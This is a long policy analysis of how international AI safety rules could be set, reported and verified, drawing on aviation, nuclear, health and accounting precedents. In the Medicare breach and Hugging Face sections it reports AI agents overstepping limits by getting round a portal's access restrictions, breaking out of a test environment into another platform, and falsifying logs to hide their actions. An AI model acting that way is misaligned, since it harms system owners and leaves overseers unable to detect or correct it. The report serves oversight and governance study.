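For the purposes of trade law, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could write the standard. ISO usually takes about three years, so the text might be ready in early 2030. National standards bodies would vote on it, and approval requires the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Governments would not have to adopt the standard. A country that already required isolation would have a reason to align its rule with the standard, but a country without such a rule would not have to introduce one.

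The EU route takes longest. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. At that pace, a standard would be finished in early 2033. A proposed reform would cut the average to four years. The Commission's existing request covers high-risk systems, so a standard for frontier models would probably need a new request. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover the isolation of a pre-release test.

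The code of practice would be much quicker. Experts drafted the first version in about ten months, between September 2024 and July 2025, so a chapter on containment could perhaps be ready by late 2027. It would cover companies that signed it. Others would have to show in another way that they met the Act's requirements, and the exemption for testing might make it unclear what those requirements are.

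| Route | Earliest plausible date | Whom it binds | What a refusing state owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | September 2029 | Member states | Notice of how its practice differs |
| Shipping | July 2030 | Parties that do not object in time | An objection before the deadline |
| Trade law | Text in early 2030, no date for adoption | Governments that regulate the same thing | Nothing if it has no rule, a justification if its rule departs from the standard |
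| EU standard | Early 2033, or 2031 after reform | Companies selling in the EU, which may prove compliance another way | EU members cannot opt out, other states owe nothing |
| EU code of practice | Late 2027 | Companies that sign | EU members have no opt-out from the Act, other states owe nothing |

A single legislature could move faster by naming the standard in its own law. It would have to choose between citing a dated edition, which may become obsolete, and citing the standard "as amended", which lets a standards committee change the law without a vote in parliament.

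None of these routes, as described, puts an inspector in the test lab. According to Biometric Update, standards in general can specify what evidence an agent must leave behind, but not who inspects compliance or what penalty follows a failure.

### Slow standards and fast models

New frontier models appear every few months. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that the evaluator METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies at once. If a leading company replaces its best model every four months, eight generations will pass while a standard goes through ICAO's procedure, and 18 will pass during the average European procedure.

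Late standards have already helped delay part of the EU's AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* forecast that the full set of standards would not be ready until late 2026. The EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that the amendment cites late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. A vaguer law that started on time might have protected people better in the meantime.

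The European Commission can adopt common specifications instead when standards are not ready. The proposed reform would clarify when to use them, let companies rely on interim drafts, and bring in other standards organisations where the need is urgent.

Speed matters less for some standards than for others. A list of dangerous capabilities could be out of date within a year. A rule to disconnect the test network should last longer, although a more capable agent may find a way out that its drafters didn't foresee.

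### International AI standards in late 2026

The best-known AI standards are about how organisations manage themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems (Legara, 2026, *What boards should demand from AI*).

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 19 October 2026. That was more than five years after CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management by providers of high-risk systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act only. A company could have excellent management procedures under both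 ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 and still run a badly isolated test.

Standards for AI agents are at an earlier stage. Biometric Update reports that the security group of the ITU, the UN's communications agency, has gone from eight work items on agents to 25 in a year. A second ITU group, launched in July with the backing of 54 governments, is drafting specifications for identity and trust that feed into this work. The topics include monitoring an agent's behaviour, keeping records that an auditor can check and suspending an agent, all of which would help with containment. But ITU recommendations are voluntary until governments put them into national rules, and the World Bank has advised governments not to wait for the standards to mature.

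### Independent auditors or legal force

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants independent standards because he does not trust an American regulator to stay independent. He argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. He would build on what companies already do, such as Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But companies can't provide an independent check that they followed their own procedures, so Gadinis proposes a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to verify that each developer meets it.

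His model is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. Since 2001 the members of its standard-setting board have worked full time, given up their ties to firms and drawn salaries from a foundation they do not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, mostly securities regulators, gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

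This is good evidence that a private body can write rules for most of the world, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without state power. The club reformed because a regulator that controlled access to American capital markets insisted, and companies elsewhere follow the standards because their countries' laws require it.

Auditors also need oversight. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors would face the same temptation to please their clients if developers chose and paid them.

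Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to the US-led standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed at the G7 summit. It recommends accepting the offer only if government and civil society take part in the process and the resulting framework is enforceable. If the standards cover only technical matters, Brookings argues, companies get the uniform rules they want and governments merely appear to be acting. It also wants standards for how companies behave in the market, for example in giving other developers access to computing power, though these have more to do with competition than with safety.

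Brookings cites two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force, whose blacklist damages a country's access to finance, and the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules for banks. (Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee in 1974. Brookings says G7 leaders created it after the 2008 crisis, but that crisis led to Basel III, the committee's third set of rules.) National regulators enforce the Basel rules, and much of the blacklist's force comes from how banks and governments treat the countries on it. So an AI standard could be enforceable in the sense Brookings wants even if the body that wrote it had no power to punish anyone.

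Brookings goes too far in calling a standard with voluntary compliance only a suggestion. One of its own examples, the basic internet protocol TCP/IP, spread without penalties because computers needed it to connect. Developers have no such incentive to adopt containment, since skipping it saves them time and money while much of the risk falls on other people's computers. The argument for giving standards of this kind legal force is strong.

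### Who writes the rules

Companies know the most about frontier models, so any standards body will want their engineers. Involving them creates a risk of industry capture, where companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that big technology companies dominate JTC 21. It objected that the public could not see whom the experts worked for or read the committee's minutes, even though the EU's top court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

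In reply, the European Commission pointed out that it writes the request for a standard and can refuse to cite the result. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission described standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity" and said it could not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard followed EU procedure and met the law's requirements.

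The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). It found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

That clears the Commission's conduct, but it does not settle whether large companies dominate the committee. In August 2025 the Commission had told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it would have struggled to refute them with figures. A final review is also a limited defence against capture, because officials can see when a draft contradicts the law but will find it harder to notice a useful test that nobody proposed, or a limit just loose enough for every existing product to pass.

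Gadinis reports that the AI Act copied almost intact the system of rules, executive review and monitoring that companies had already built. He takes this as a sign that company governance works and that regulation follows it. A critic could see it as evidence of regulatory capture. Gadinis's accounting model would at least stop people from writing standards while working for the companies that must follow them.

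Aviation has a similar safeguard that an AI treaty could copy. Article 50 of the Chicago Convention bars states' representatives on the ICAO Council from being actively involved in an international airline or having a financial interest in one. Engineers from industry can still advise, but they do not vote on adopting standards.

Wider government participation may help too. At the June meeting of the ITU's security group, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow or receive aid from the World Bank, according to Biometric Update. Many of those governments have no frontier developer to protect. But they also have few engineers who have worked on frontier models, so they may often have to rely on companies to tell them what is technically feasible.

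## Reporting incidents and convening states at a capability threshold

Standards take years to write, but governments may need to respond to a dangerous model within days. Some proposals therefore add quicker powers. The Finnish-Norwegian call proposes convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold, and the signatories of the Paris Call promise early warnings of serious incidents.

Convening states in an emergency requires five things. An event has to trigger the process. Someone has to detect that event, and someone (usually a government) has to report it by a deadline. A person or group of states needs the authority to call the meeting. The rules also have to settle what the meeting can decide, from a joint statement to a binding order. A gap in one part can make the rest useless. For example, a precisely defined trigger doesn't help if the only people who can detect the event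 have no duty to report it.

### Compute, capability or an incident as the trigger

Training compute is the easiest trigger to measure. For a standard language model, the number of operations used in training is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024, takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act already has a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notice can arrive before the model exists.

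A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models, partly because the same amount of compute produces more ability every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below a threshold set at today's figure. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Training compute also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model later run together.

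Models would also cross a low compute threshold too often for ministers to meet each time. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. A compute threshold seems better suited to deciding which developers must register and test their models.

Measured capability is closer than training compute to what worries governments. States could agree to meet when a model first shows that it can, for example, break into a well-defended company network without human help. This works only if the tests are reliable and someone other than the developer sees the results. A capability trigger also comes later than a compute trigger, because nobody can test a model before training has produced one. Each threshold is most useful the first time a model crosses it. Competitors may follow within months, so the body would need a series of thresholds and a way to add new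 ones.

A capability rating can also miss dangers that come from how people use the model. Biometric Update notes that an agent's risk depends on its passwords, tools and network access as well as on the model. In a November paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes rating the model as the developer will deploy it and revisiting the rating after updates or safeguard failures. He would have developers confidentially notify a regulator when a model has both serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure, even before an incident, because releasing such a model already changes what attackers can do.

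An incident trigger requires no forecast, and it is hard to deny that a break-in happened. But the response comes only after the harm, and the first incident of some kinds could be catastrophic. The trigger also fails if nobody notices the incident, and one in Australia went unnoticed for nearly two months.

### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government made no public announcement for almost three days. By then workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had set off radiation alarms, and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation. Near the reactor, children went on drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or teenagers in the affected areas at the time of the accident. UN scientists attribute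 a large share of these cancers to the iodine, and prompt warnings about milk would have prevented many of them.

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter to another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. Every party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one available at all hours.

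The convention sets no deadline in hours for reporting and no penalty for failing to report. It also doesn't provide for an emergency meeting, though the IAEA's governing board can hold one under its own rules.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to a probable source in the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear complex stands. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible, and no state has admitted to the release. The convention sets no numerical threshold for notification, so a government could argue that it owed no notice because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone.

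In both cases, other countries could detect the release with their own instruments. They have no comparable way to detect that an AI agent has escaped from a test in California, unless they notice it attacking something of theirs.

### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more developed system, which governments revised after a harmful delay in reporting. SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. China had no legal duty to report it, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The disease spread to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people.

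The 2005 version of the International Health Regulations covers any event that may become an international emergency. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: the public health impact is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice.

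The WHO can use news stories and other unofficial reports without waiting for the state to notify it. It can ask the state to verify them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours.

The WHO's Director-General can then convene a committee of outside experts and declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The affected state may object but has no veto, and the Director-General doesn't need the committee's agreement. In July 2022 its members leaned nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. The declaration lets him issue non-binding temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless he renews them.

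The WHO's system for reporting outbreaks and declaring emergencies has failed at several points. In 2014 the WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March but did not declare an emergency until August, when almost 1,000 people had died.

The first problem with COVID-19 was reporting. WHO staff learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice that Wuhan's health authority had posted online. They asked China for verification the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The expert committee was divided over whether to declare an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros declared one on 30 January. Many governments still did little until March, and an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a "lost month".

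Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer COVID-19 cases by the end of February that year if it had started its control measures a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had started them three weeks earlier. These estimates are for earlier control measures rather than earlier reporting, which helps only if someone acts on the report.

Governments can also suffer for reporting quickly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa against the WHO's advice. An AI regime would have the same problem if the first company to report a new kind of failure were the only one to lose customers or face prosecution.

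### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent researching public spending on medicines requested data from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent got around the restrictions, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no sign of access to patient records.

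Australia's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, during a review of its models' misbehaviour begun after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it told Services Australia, which runs the portal, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the month "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia took another five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra as well.

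Suppose a treaty had required OpenAI to tell the US government within 24 hours of discovery, and the US government to tell a named contact in Australia, the Signals Directorate, within another 24 hours.

| Step | What happened | With the reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds the breach | 11 August | 11 August |
| Australia's government receives notice | 10 September | 13 August |
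| The Signals Directorate learns of it | 15 September | 13 August |

Australia would have heard 28 days sooner, after 56 days instead of 84. OpenAI's wish to investigate first does not justify a month's delay, because the first notice could have been a few lines long, with the validated facts to follow. In those 28 days, Australian officials could have secured the portal (an old system whose data the responsible minister has since asked to have moved elsewhere) and checked the three other health and crime-statistics sites that might have been affected.

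The extra month of warning would have made little difference in this case. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Information Age reports that the agents' activity on the other three sites appeared to be normal use of public information. The warning would have mattered a great deal if the agent had taken patient records or left itself a way to regain access.

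The reporting duty would not shorten the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. It might even lengthen such delays, since a company can avoid having anything to report by not searching its logs. Companies should therefore also have to review what their agents did in any test that gave them internet access. If OpenAI had done this in June, it would have known about the breach before the attack on Hugging Face. That probably would not have prevented the attack, because the Medicare agent was on the internet to do its task, while the Hugging Face agents broke out of a closed test environment.

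Whether a breach like this must be reported also depends on how the trigger is worded. The breach was unusual and crossed a border, so a two-out-of-four rule adapted from the health regulations would probably have required a report even though the harm was minor. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to the state's emergency services office, which does little to help the Australian government.

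A meeting of states would probably have been excessive. Asking other developers to look for similar cases would have been more useful. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents of agents accessing outside systems. They also quote Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who thinks governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. That is reasonable, and Australia's taskforce is looking at whether anyone broke the law. But the threat of prosecution discourages prompt reporting unless the law treats a company that reports quickly more leniently than one that hides a breach.

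### The Hugging Face attack

The July attack would count as serious by almost any test. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the platform and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The UN's scientific panel called it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI.

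The incident would still not have set off some triggers. A compute threshold would have flagged the models, if at all, when OpenAI trained them, and would not have warned that this test was about to go wrong. A capability threshold depends on evaluations, and the agents escaped during one. A rule copied from the nuclear convention might not have applied, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States. An AI treaty would do better to base its trigger on whether the same failure could happen at developers in other countries.

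Reporting speed mattered less here than in Australia, because OpenAI acknowledged the attack the same month. A 24-hour reporting duty would have saved a few weeks at most. Accuracy is a bigger concern. If agents falsify logs, even an honest first account from the developer may be wrong, so the rules should require the developer to preserve all its records and correct its report as it learns more.

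The case for a meeting is much stronger for this attack than for the Australian incident. The UN Security Council held its high-level meeting on AI on 23 September, about two months after the attack. If the director of an international body could have convened states within a week, they would have met by early August. States could have shared a technical account of how the agents got out, and asked every developer to recheck its test networks and search its logs for similar behaviour. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its search on 11 August, and in September it revealed six other cases of misaligned behaviour. Other companies might have found and disclosed their own cases sooner if governments had asked them in August.

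But the attack and the Medicare breach would already have happened. States with only convening power could not have made OpenAI suspend its tests or admit an investigator. They could have recommended both steps, but each government would then have had to use its own law. In Global News, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, criticizes the Paris Call on related grounds, arguing that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up.

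### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China were already discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents when US officials spoke against global control of AI at the United Nations in September. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator at the Security Council the next day and said cooperation should focus on sharing best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for emergency response mechanisms.

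The Straits Times reports that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in May but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Khaama Press's *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that China did not publicly endorse the proposal at first and that the AI talks excluded US export controls on chips.

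Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), was equally brief.

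By mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that it would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

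| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US–China channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release that could matter to another state's safety | Two of four questions, or a listed disease | "Incidents", undefined |
| Who detects it | The responsible state, or its neighbours' instruments | National authorities, or the WHO from other sources | Not specified |
| Who reports, and how fast | The responsible state, "forthwith" | The state, within 24 hours of its assessment | Each government, rapidly |
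| Who calls a meeting | Nobody under the convention | The WHO's Director-General | Not specified |
| What can follow | Further information | Declared emergency, non-binding recommendations | Not specified |

Experts who spoke to VOA expect very different thresholds for reporting an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover a breach like Australia's if it happened in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, the same breach would go unreported. Neither threshold would have helped Australia, because the channel has only two members.

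Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The reported agreement concerns weapons more than incident reporting, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement mentioned it. The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

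The AI dialogue between China and the US is part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That gives it senior officials and a regular schedule, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful during periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

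He also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has only part of such a system. Biometric Update describes the federal process for the most capable models as voluntary, and California's binding rules require companies to report to the state. The US government could therefore be unable to warn China about an incident because no company had been required to report it to federal officials.

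## Monitoring and verification

A government that receives an incident report has to take the company's word for it unless someone can check. The access an inspector needs depends on the rule. If developers must isolate dangerous agents during tests, an inspector would need to enter the test lab and read its logs. If the rule limits the size of training runs, the body would need to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. If a model must pass a safety test before release, the body would need access to the model and some assurance that the company releases the same version that was tested.

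Many plans for inspecting AI borrow from the IAEA, which has been checking promises about nuclear material since the 1960s.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state first declares this material and gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear plants, then keeps accounts and reports changes.

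Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved anything. For each plant the agency works out how much material is missing:

$$\text{missing} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

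Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and ends with 109. One kilogram is missing. Someone may have stolen it, but measurement error is more likely. The IAEA's benchmark is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, so one kilogram would not cause alarm by itself. Accounting works less well at large plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the benchmark. This is one reason the agency also relies on cameras and seals.

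Each year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards. Samples can contradict a state's declaration even when inspectors find no hidden material. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council.

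This system had a serious gap, because inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Joining is voluntary, though. Iran had been applying the protocol provisionally and stopped in February 2021.

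### What carries over to AI

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium and plutonium. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of them, and the biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. China has its own, less advanced supply chain, which a treaty would also have to cover.

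Several of the works that Hatz reviews propose building AI verification around chips. One of them, by Sastry and colleagues, points out two ways in which the comparison between chips and uranium fails. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) can run it without repeating the training.

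Copying makes model weights hard to track by accounting. Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium leaves a shortfall. When someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and the accounts still balance. An international body could count chips much as the IAEA counts plutonium, but it would have to protect weights by other means, mainly good security at the data centres that hold them.

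Another difference is that progress in algorithms reduces the computing power needed for a given AI ability every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A country with a million AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, could do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year. A banned run could take less than 1% of this, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time to rule one out. If the computing power needed keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, then after two years they would have to account for 99.9% to rule out a model of the same ability.

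This is a worst case, since the unexplained time would probably be spread over many chips in small gaps. But it shows that a system accurate enough today may not be accurate enough by the time a treaty enters into force.

AI is also harder to sort into permitted and forbidden uses. Inspectors can tell a lot about what a state's uranium is for by measuring how enriched it is, but the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a dangerous model. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles that verification is easier if states make permitted systems look different from restricted ones. There is a proposal to do this with chips.

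Hatz finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA as a model. AI differs technically from nuclear weapons, private companies lead its development, and governments have never agreed about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Baker, who reviewed the record of nuclear arms control in 2023, is more optimistic. He argues that states could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. That seems right for limits on large training runs. It is less convincing for rules on how a model behaves, because counting chips cannot show whether a model follows them.

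### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes most companies and universities. It divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it declared, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

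Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this, which they call layers. Three use hardware and three use people.

| Layer | What it measures | What it could catch | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip ran | Work that differs from the declaration | Code, data and models | Basic versions are common, but not ones that rival states could trust |
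| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Parts of models and training data | Could fit existing chips, but needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | Computing time missing from the declaration | Little from the sensors, but code and data when inspectors repeat the work | Unsolved technical problems |
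| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Any violation, including hidden sites | Trade and state secrets, unless the rules limit what staff may report | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Answers, and contradictions between them | Any violation | The same, plus the privacy of those interviewed | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and other intelligence | Any violation | Anything an agency can obtain | Long established, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

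A power meter could give inspectors a rough total for how much computing a data centre has done. The developer would declare what it used that computing for, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. If the declared jobs are genuine and add up to the total, little computing is left over for a secret one.

Choosing where to repeat the work is difficult. Inspectors need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the computers used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order". Ding, also in Hatz's review, found a similar obstacle in American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. More complex technology required closer cooperation, so each side risked exposing more sensitive information.

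Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper way to make permitted use look different from prohibited use, as Hickey recommends. A data centre could arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions efficiently, because sending text requires little data, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but not the code. This looks like one of the most promising ideas in either paper, although it suits only data centres that don't need to train models.

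Devices attached to known chips cannot find unknown ones, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on spotting secret data centres. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Later, they might verify a chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world. This would reveal less about a data centre than a visit, but it requires chips that are much harder to tamper with.

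In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design of suitable network taps as an open problem. They expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the hardware layers until there is substantial progress, and they want governments to fund pilot projects and attempts to break the proposed systems.

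The verification layers that are nearly ready are also the ones whose reliability nobody knows. A whistleblower programme works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it, and interviews work only if inspectors can detect lies. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. A treaty signed in 2027 could probably use inspectors, chip counts, cameras and protected whistleblowers. These would make it much harder to hide a large number of chips, but they would be less effective at showing what a declared data centre was doing unless governments let inspectors see a great deal.

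Verification also creates dangers. A device that can monitor a chip may also be able to switch it off, which would give whoever controls the device enormous power. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through mechanisms like this.

### Testing by permission

No treaty lets inspectors into AI data centres. Governments have mostly tested frontier models by agreement with the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also relies on voluntary access.

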